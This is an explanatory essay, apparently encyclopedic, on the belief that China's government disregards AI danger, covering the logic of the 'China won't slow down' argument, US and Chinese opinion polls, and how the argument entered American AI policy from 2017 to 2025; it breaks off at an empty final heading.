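# The belief that foreign governments disregard AI danger

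## What the belief claims and how it can be tested

Many people, especially in the United States, believe that foreign governments do not care about the dangers of artificial intelligence and will pursue the power it offers whatever the risk. They nearly always mean China's government. People mostly bring the belief up to argue that their own country cannot slow down because China will not.

Several examples date from September 2026. On September 12 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow development. Three days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). On the same question, President Donald Trump said the United States was "leading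 China in AI" and should stay ahead, according to Chen's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026).

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) sets out the argument as he often hears it. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The reasoning is older than the current debate. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had chosen to, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017.

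### The technology and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a Chinese-led report for the World Internet Conference, defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the frontier moves. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so its developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

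*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the widest international survey of the dangers. It draws on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with a Chinese member. Three of the dangers it covers matter most here.

- **Misuse.** Someone uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into computer networks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Misuse is harder to prevent and to trace with open-weight models, as IISD, a Canadian policy institute, noted in its summary of the report.
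- **Accidents.** A system fails though nobody meant harm. It writes faulty code, say, or gives wrong medical advice that a patient follows.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Getting control back could be expensive or worse, in the account of ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

A government may view these dangers differently. Even one that cares only about power has a strong reason to fear loss of control, because a system that escapes its makers takes power away from them. The same government might welcome a model that breaks into networks, as long as its own agencies hold it. "Does China care about AI danger?" is therefore several questions. The military one is especially hard to answer from public documents, and Qiao and colleagues leave military AI out of their report.

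### Four claims in one sentence

"China will not slow down, so we cannot" packs together four claims about a foreign government:

1. It does not see the danger.
2. It does not act on the danger.
3. It would race on if others slowed.
4. It so makes restraint at home pointless.

People tend to accept or reject these as a package, but each can be true while the next is false.

A government that does not recognize the risk of losing control of AI may still reduce the danger from it. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, a company cannot legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and met its standards. The main purpose of those standards is political control, but a regulator that can hold back a model over its politics also has the means to hold one back over its ability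 to design a pathogen.

A government that does not restrict its AI companies today might still do so if its rival slowed down. It may be leaving them alone only because it fears falling behind, and a slower rival would ease that fear.

Even if a foreign government would keep racing, restraint at home could still be worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers" who expect to build on American work on safety. If their progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, even without a treaty. The essay *America First* examines this possibility. A country that takes more care also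 lowers the chance of an accident in its own laboratories, whatever happens abroad.

A government can also see the danger and race anyway. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Matt Sheehan, 2024) found growing concern about extreme risks among Chinese scientists and officials, but it also found policy advisers repeating an old Communist Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Some critics of the belief quote Chinese speeches about AI risk, but this answers only the claim that Beijing does not see the danger, which is the claim that matters least for American policy.

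"We cannot" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a pause by America alone or a joint pause with China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock dialogue, one speaker keeps proposing that both countries pause the training of new models, while the other keeps objecting to a pause by America alone. The objection that China would race on if America stopped applies only to stopping alone. An objection to a joint pause has to be that China would refuse to sign or would cheat, and the answer to cheating depends on verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Johnson himself seems to hold only part of the belief. He rejected a moratorium, yet in the same remarks he expected Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another".

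### What looks like indifference from outside

Four other things can produce the silence, the missing rules or the hostile replies that outsiders read as not caring.

Some worry about AI concerns a different danger, mass unemployment. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how this fear has spread from ordinary Chinese people to, as best as outsiders can tell, senior Party officials.

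A government may also fail to act on AI danger because it lacks the means. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, but the absence of such arrangements is weak evidence of what a country's ministers fear.

Secrecy has the same effect. Sheehan writes that rumors circulated throughout 2024 that Beijing was seriously considering a national AI safety institute, while the government said nothing officially. Much of the public debate is also in Chinese, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes foreigners who cannot read it and assume it does not exist.

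The last is distrust of the other side's motives. Amodei's essay called for both a slowdown and tighter export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, read the official replies closely and found that they dealt overwhelmingly with how Americans talk about China and only lightly with slowing down.

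A government may do nothing about AI danger because it is indifferent, because it lacks the means to act, or because it distrusts a rival. None of these reasons excuses inaction, since a weapon that a terrorist makes with a model's help does the same harm in each case. But knowing the reason helps predict what would change the government's conduct. A state without means may accept help, and one that distrusts its rival may respond to inspection or to a proposal that doesn't come with new sanctions, while an indifferent state would respond to none of these.

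### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers use "safety" for the prevention of harm in general, as in aviation, and "security" for protection against attackers, a distinction that the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. Chinese readers infer the meaning from context, while readers of an English translation depend on the translator's choice of word.

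For years Party leaders have repeated that China must "ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable". *Anquan* can mean "safe", which would make this a demand that AI not cause harm and that its operators be able to stop it. It can also mean "secure", which would make it a demand that China, not a foreign supplier or enemy, control the technology. Sheehan judges from the context that leaders long meant something close to "secure". Decoding China's *Security* explains that in *guojia anquan*, the phrase for national security, the word also covers protecting the Party's hold on power.

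Mistranslation can mislead in both directions. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gave a Chinese think tank's paper the English title "AI Security White Paper", which suggests cybersecurity, yet the passage that explains AI's *anquan* (safety or security) implications begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Readers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that "AI safety" in a Chinese standard means what it does in California. China Media Project examined a 2025 standard that names 31 main risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that lists risks familiar elsewhere, including bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, along with rules for answering questions about Chinese politics and history. Readers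 can avoid both mistakes by checking which harms a text describes.

### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about what a government thinks comes in five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest: statements, institutions, binding rules, developers' practice, and restraint that means giving up something valuable for safety.

The acts are ordered by how much more likely each is from a government that cares about AI danger than from one that does not. A speech is weak evidence, because an indifferent government that wants a good reputation abroad will give one too. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, but Sheehan points out that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that Beijing had another reason to sign, the fear of being shut out of international rule-making. An institution is stronger evidence, because it needs a budget and staff and makes someone responsible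 for dealing with the danger. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, raised the standing of several prominent advocates of AI safety, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

A law is stronger evidence than a speech because it binds the country's own companies and takes up their time and money every month. But a law alone doesn't show whether officials enforce it or why they wrote it. Developers' practice helps settle the first question, since it shows what companies do when the rule gets in their way. The strongest evidence is a government holding back a profitable model or accepting foreign inspectors in its data centers, because an indifferent government would have little reason to make such a sacrifice.

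Scholars of international relations call acts like these costly signals. CSET defines them as statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it fails to follow through, and groups them by when the sender bears the cost. A leader can stake their reputation on a public pledge. A government can spend money at the start, for instance by building test facilities, or take on a continuing cost, such as accounting for the chips in its data centers. Some costs are reducible. For example, a developer that invests in models whose workings people can interpret spends the money first and may earn it back later. A statement can therefore be a costly signal if someone is able to punish the leader for going back on it.

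Some invented numbers show how much these kinds of evidence differ in strength. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to care about AI danger or not. If a caring government would give a speech on AI risk 90 percent of the time and an indifferent one 80 percent, hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate that the government cares from 50 percent to about 53. Suppose also that a caring government would make a real sacrifice 30 percent of the time and an indifferent one 2 percent. Seeing the sacrifice should raise the estimate from 50 percent to about 94, but not seeing it should only lower the estimate to about 42, because most caring governments wouldn't have made the sacrifice either. People who treat the absence of a sacrifice as proof of indifference usually miss how weak that evidence is.

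### What would count against each claim

| Claim about the foreign government | Findings that would count against it | Findings that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| It does not see the danger | Officials describe weapons misuse or loss of control in specific terms, in texts meant for their own bureaucracy | A line about "safe" AI in a speech to foreigners |
| It does not act on the danger | It pays for tests of these dangers and makes developers fix or delay models that fail | A rule that covers only political content |
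| It would race on if others slowed | It matches another state's restraint, or lets outsiders check its own | A slow year that a chip shortage explains |
| It makes restraint at home pointless | Restraint costs little of the lead, slows the followers too, or prevents accidents at home | Proof that foreign leaders are worried |

The claim that China would race on is the hardest to test because it concerns something that has not happened. The nearest thing to evidence is how people react to proposals to slow down. Sheehan and Zhuang report that much of the Chinese technology and policy community was skeptical of the American calls for a slowdown but did not reject them, and that some influential policy figures told the two researchers they were interested in pacing. Private remarks to foreign researchers are weak evidence, like other statements, but they count against the idea that nobody near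 power in China would consider slowing down.

The timing of AI rules can also mislead, because a government may add or drop a rule when it feels stronger or weaker, even if its view of AI's danger hasn't changed. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, China's leaders thought their country was behind and put economic stimulus first. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model near the frontier in early 2025, they grew more confident and promised to create and improve AI laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

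### Why China, and why the United States by the same test

China gets most of the attention because the everyday argument names it, and because the argument only works against a state that could keep advancing its AI while the United States held back. Few other governments could make American restraint pointless. Sheehan calls China the key competitor of the United States in advanced AI. In the summer of 2026, Chinese companies released open-weight models that "landed close to the US capability frontier", according to a JPMorgan analysis quoted in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, another Global Times article.

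The American government has to face the same test, partly because a standard that only foreigners can fail is not useful. Chinese commentators also hold the same belief about the United States. "No company will actually slow down," the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi; in Ma's view, companies all want others to slow down while they keep going. A suspicious official in Beijing could find support for this in Johnson's remark that AI companies "can self-regulate", but only by ignoring Johnson's call for independent auditors and more transparency from developers. An American could make a similar mistake by quoting the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", without asking what Chinese policy advisers think of slowing down.

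## What people think of AI danger and of each other's governments

Many polls cover AI and many cover China, but few cover both. As of early December 2026, no known poll had measured how many Americans think China would slow its AI development if the United States did. Estimates of how common the belief is therefore have to rely on related questions, mostly about trust.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

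The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, ran the broadest of these surveys, reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Pew surveyed 3,605 Americans in March 2025 and 28,333 adults in 24 other countries, by phone, in person or online, early that year. It asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Pew did not survey people in China, so the results don't show how much they trust the United States to regulate AI.

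The table gives the percentage of people in selected countries who had "a lot of" or "some" trust. The median is for all 25 countries.

| Where people live | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
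| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Only the Japanese trust China less on AI than Americans do. But distrust of China is not universal, and people in other countries who distrust China often distrust the United States too. In France, 74 percent had little or no trust in China on AI, and 71 percent had little or no trust in the United States. In Mexico, Indonesia, Turkey, South Africa and Argentina, more people trusted China than trusted the United States.

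People usually trust their own government more than either superpower. Greeks, however, trusted China more. Americans split almost evenly on their own government, with 44 percent trusting it and 47 percent not. Among Republicans, whose party held the presidency, 54 percent trusted it, compared with 36 percent of Democrats.

These answers are only a rough guide to the belief, because Pew asked whether people trusted governments to regulate AI "effectively", and Greeks who distrust their own government on AI probably doubt its ability more than its good will. The answers also depend heavily on what people think of a country in general. In Turkey, 55 percent of those with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, against 21 percent of those with an unfavorable view, and Poushter and colleagues found the same pattern in all 25 countries.

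### The polls closest to the belief

*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), from America's New Majority Project, comes closest to measuring the belief itself. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online on May 11–14, 2024. They asked how much voters trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements limiting AI development. Seventy-four percent had no trust, 14 percent had some, 4 percent had a great deal and 9 percent didn't know.

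The 74 percent figure probably overstates how certain people are. McLaughlin gave voters with only a little trust no option between "somewhat trust" and "no trust". Pew's scale included "not too much trust", which 26 percent of Americans chose for China, while 49 percent chose "no trust at all". Together those groups make up 75 percent, close to McLaughlin's figure, although Pew asked a different question a year later and had no political sponsor. The finding that distrust of China on AI is widespread is solid, but perhaps only half of Americans have no trust in it at all.

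Older voters were much less likely to trust the Party to keep an AI agreement. Among baby boomers and older voters, 89 percent had no trust in it, compared with 30 percent of Generation Z, the youngest voters. Another 49 percent of Generation Z had at least some trust. The gap between Republicans (82 percent with no trust) and Democrats (66 percent) was smaller.

The question concerns a joint agreement, so it bears on whether China would cheat. It does not cover whether Beijing sees the danger of AI or what it would do if America slowed down alone. No published question covers whether Washington would keep such an agreement, so it is unclear how much of the distrust is specific to China and how much applies to governments and treaties in general.

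American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China, had YouGov poll 1,000 registered voters in May. Asked to choose between two statements about Chinese companies, 70 percent chose the statement that the Communist Party controls both the companies and the military, so helping one can help the other. The voters also rated how much Chinese progress in AI worried them in six areas. Hacking and surveillance generally came near the top, and biological research came last in nearly every generation. These are largely fears of what China would deliberately do with AI that works, so they are weak evidence that Americans think China is careless.

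Some of the distrust has little to do with AI. In YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), from late November, 28 percent of Americans called China an enemy and another 32 percent called it unfriendly. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, in a panel of 2,000 adults, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it but were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, concluded that the worry comes from how people see China more broadly. That is a reasonable reading, although a survey taken at one time can't establish cause.

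A better poll would ask a random half of its respondents what China would do if the United States slowed down, and the other half what the United States would do if China slowed down. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much Americans think of China as a special case.

### What Americans conclude from it

Most Americans distrust China on AI but reject the conclusion that their own country must not slow down.

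The clearest recent evidence is a survey of 2,140 adults conducted September 24–28, 2026, nine days after Johnson ruled out a moratorium. It found that 64 percent of adults, and 54 percent of Republicans, thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, while 8 percent of adults thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

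Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults in a Gallup survey would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent would put speed first. But the question, as Vigers and Lall describe it, named no country and asked about "maintaining" rules without specifying them, which makes the cautious answer easy to give.

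Change Research put the case for speed more strongly, telling 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 that stricter rules might give China the lead in AI. A majority still preferred the stricter rules, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Republicans were more divided than others, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. Change Research had found much the same in March 2025, when it warned voters that American companies might become less competitive.

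Other polls had similar results, though some of their sponsors had a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, found in 2024 that most voters were skeptical of racing China without rules at home, according to TIME. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations. University of Maryland researchers, who had no such stake, found in an August 2025 survey that majorities of both parties were open to the argument that regulation harms innovation but still favored five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, according to CISSM (2025), the university's center for security studies.

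Americans still care which country leads in AI. In RAND's panel, 72 percent rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72 percent gave a similar score to their concern about Chinese leadership. A March 2025 Change Research poll found majority support for slowing China's AI development. American Compass found that 58 percent favored banning all sales of advanced AI chips to China. Many voters evidently want both to hold China back and to regulate AI at home.

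They also favor working with other countries, even with China. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust to oversee the most powerful AI systems. The choices included the US government, a foreign government, a private company and no oversight. People preferred partnerships, either between several nations or between government and business, although they had also rated American dominance in AI as very important. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 59 percent supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20 percent did not. People can doubt that China would keep its word and still want a treaty, particularly one that allows inspections.

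Johnson warned that America would "lose our edge", but most Americans did not think their country was ahead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36 percent thought China was more advanced and 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent considered the two equal, and a third weren't sure.

People who express strong opinions about AI in polls may give those opinions little weight when they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A politician who ignores the majority that supports safety rules may therefore lose few votes.

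### How the wording moves the answers

The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project shows how much mentioning China can change voters' answers. Near the start, McLaughlin asked voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. Sixty-six percent chose limits and 19 percent chose speed.

McLaughlin then told respondents that slowing AI at home could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in the technology, and asked whether Chinese leadership or rapid development in the United States was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent chose Chinese leadership, 36 percent chose rapid development, and the rest didn't know. After the question about trust in the Communist Party, McLaughlin repeated its original question. Support for limits had fallen to 50 percent, and support for rapid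 development had risen to 33 percent. The sponsor told readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", but added that rapid development was still a minority position.

The same people answered twice, so part of the shift may have come from the repetition. Someone who hears a question again after several others about China can guess what the pollster is testing. A stronger test would ask only a random half of the sample the China questions and compare the halves. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier experiment of that kind, in which Americans read different short articles about an arms race with China, one of them nationalist in tone. The researchers concluded that warnings about the dangers of such a race have to explain the policy trade-offs.

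Even with these weaknesses, the 2024 result is informative because the poll's sponsor wanted to know how to weaken support for limits. The pollster raised the Chinese threat just beforehand, and respondents still favored limits by 17 points. The sponsor's bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result, as it might in polls by groups that favor regulation.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans think it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. In Pew's poll, 43 percent said leading the world in AI was "extremely" or "very" important and another 34 percent said "somewhat", for a total of 77 percent, close to Gallup's figure. American Compass also let people answer that AI is not a race and that everyone benefits from technological progress. A quarter chose that answer, and only 50 percent said winning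 the race was at least somewhat important, according to the detailed results, though the summary gives 54 percent.

### Worry about AI in China and elsewhere

Some Americans see China's enthusiasm for AI as evidence of indifference to its dangers. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) cites a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 69 percent of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. In 2022, the polling company Ipsos found 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States.

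But Americans are unusual too. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, the same share as in Italy and a larger share than in the other 23 countries. The median was 34 percent. The share was 21 percent in Israel and 16 percent in South Korea, the lowest. Few people would conclude from South Korea's figure that its government does not care about AI danger, and low public concern is no better evidence of that in China.

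Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. They posted the survey on platforms open only to current students and paid a small sum for each response. Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. Around 60 percent of Americans supported a pause when YouGov asked a similar question in 2023. Seventeen percent of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, whereas 44 percent of Americans in another YouGov poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

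Other answers from the same students suggest they were not indifferent. Eighty-five percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li also asked about worry over AI in daily life, using the exact wording of an American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. About half of the students had little or no worry, compared with 72 percent of American adults.

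How high existential risk from AI ranked depended on what else was on the list. Among possible causes of human extinction, the students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) last, behind nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, as Americans had in the Rethink Priorities survey. But when the list contained only risks from AI, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

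Other Chinese respondents showed a similar mix of hope and caution. The Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research group, found that 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and about 6 percent supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. But 91 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services. The center also surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields, three-quarters of whom thought "strong AI" (human-level AI and superintelligence) was possible. Most did not expect it before 2050, and people who think a danger is decades away can take it seriously without seeing a reason to pause now.

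Optimism about AI is therefore weak evidence of indifference to its dangers. People can believe that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks and still recognize the risks, just as many people who are glad to have cars also want brakes and speed limits. Chinese optimism may depend partly on trust that the state will keep AI under control. Poushter and colleagues found in 19 countries that people who were excited about AI trusted their own government more to regulate it than people who were concerned about AI did. In Greece, 51 percent of excited people trusted their government to do so, compared with 16 percent of concerned people. It is uncertain whether the same holds in China, but the students' strong support for both AI and regulation is consistent with this pattern.

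### How far to believe polls from China

Chinese people may not tell pollsters what they think. Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that outsiders should not take public acceptance of AI in China at face value. Censors have removed articles warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticized surveillance and a planned national cyber identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The state has also suppressed most of the independent groups that might have organized opposition. People can still complain about job losses and scams, especially if they present their complaints as calls for responsible governance.

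Wang's evidence concerns public speech, and people may be franker in an anonymous survey. But the students in Corvino and Li's survey had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Most Chinese people use WeChat every day to send messages, so a nervous student had a reason to give the approved answer.

Corvino and Li point out that Beijing promotes AI but also officially favors regulation and international cooperation. Fear of contradicting the government could therefore have inflated the 80 percent who were hopeful about AI, the 85 percent who wanted regulation, and the 61 percent who saw a need for cooperation with America. Anyone who dismisses the answers that make China look careful for this reason also has to dismiss the ones that make it look reckless. Elite students in Beijing are also a poor sample of 1.4 billion people, and they answered before two and a half years of rapid progress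 in AI.

### From public opinion to governments

Even a perfect poll of the Chinese public would be weak evidence about the Chinese government. Polls would have been a poor guide to AI policy in the United States, where voters can remove their leaders. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and would accept slower progress for the sake of safety, yet Trump has resisted slowing down.

The link between public opinion and policy is even weaker in China, but it exists. Wang notes that Beijing sometimes moves quickly against AI products it considers socially harmful, such as chatbots designed to make people emotionally dependent, and popular fear of unemployment seems to have reached senior officials. But the state decides which concerns to act on, and it can impose strict rules without public pressure or decline to impose them despite it.

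Polls showing that 74 percent of Americans distrust China also don't establish whether China deserves it. Few voters have read Chinese regulations or know what Chinese companies test for, and RAND's finding suggests that learning more about AI does not change their view of China. Voters may still be right, because the Communist Party's record in other fields gives them reasons for suspicion that require no knowledge of AI.

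## How the argument about China entered American AI policy

American executives and officials were citing China as a reason for policies they wanted years before pollsters asked voters about China and AI. Their warning about China changed little between 2017 and 2025, but the policies included bigger defense budgets, lighter privacy rules and limits on chip sales, and some contradicted one another.

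### From a Chinese plan to a Senate hearing

In 2017 China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early American reading of the plan, quotes its call to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition and its target of a $150 billion industry. The paper also notes a less alarming passage that lists a lack of "high-end chips" among the reasons China was behind.

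American defense circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the country was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", according to Transformer. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. Eight years later, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China, that they still saw no sign of such a project.

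Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument about China to oppose regulation in 2018, two years after he had courted the Chinese government. He was testifying to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" that worked under different rules.

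The rules at issue in that hearing concerned privacy, and the argument soon spread to other bills. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opponents invoked a race with China to fight measures including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill.

Defense companies that wanted contracts warned about China. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplies the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, described the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts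 worth up to $10 billion in these years.

### A commission gives it official standing

Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission warned in its 2021 final report that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The AI Now Institute says the argument about China shifted in these years from "a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutionalized position".

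Some of the people who brought the argument into government worried about AI itself as well as about China. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission, was among a small group whose work led to the export controls of October 2022. The analyst Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that policymakers in 2021 and 2022 first focused on the misuse of advanced AI by anyone and ended up focusing on China. After ChatGPT appeared, several senior officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and that whichever country built it first would keep its lead permanently.

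In his farewell address in January 2025, Joe Biden said that AI could create new threats without safeguards, but also that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records. A body that advises Congress on China had gone further in 2024, recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Altman had told officials in 2017 that China was running such a project.

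### From a California bill to the White House

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already argued, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would win "global dominance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

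Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, just as DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The day after the inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

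Both parties used this language. At a Senate hearing in May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked at the hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In his announcement of the hearing, Cruz warned against "European style regulations", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The leader of a technology trade group cited the race to defend a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

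OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The finished plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". It calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI rules, building data centers faster and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department. According to the essay in The Wire China, its criticism of Chinese models is about political censorship, which is a different complaint from saying that they are likely to escape control or help someone build a weapon.

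The goal of the race had also changed. Biden's advisers had feared that China would reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and for Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The two goals led to opposite policies on chips. Fear of a Chinese AGI is a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, but someone who wants market share may prefer to sell them there. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, personally lobbied Trump to allow sales of one such chip, the H20, arguing that China should depend on American designs.

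### What the history shows about motive

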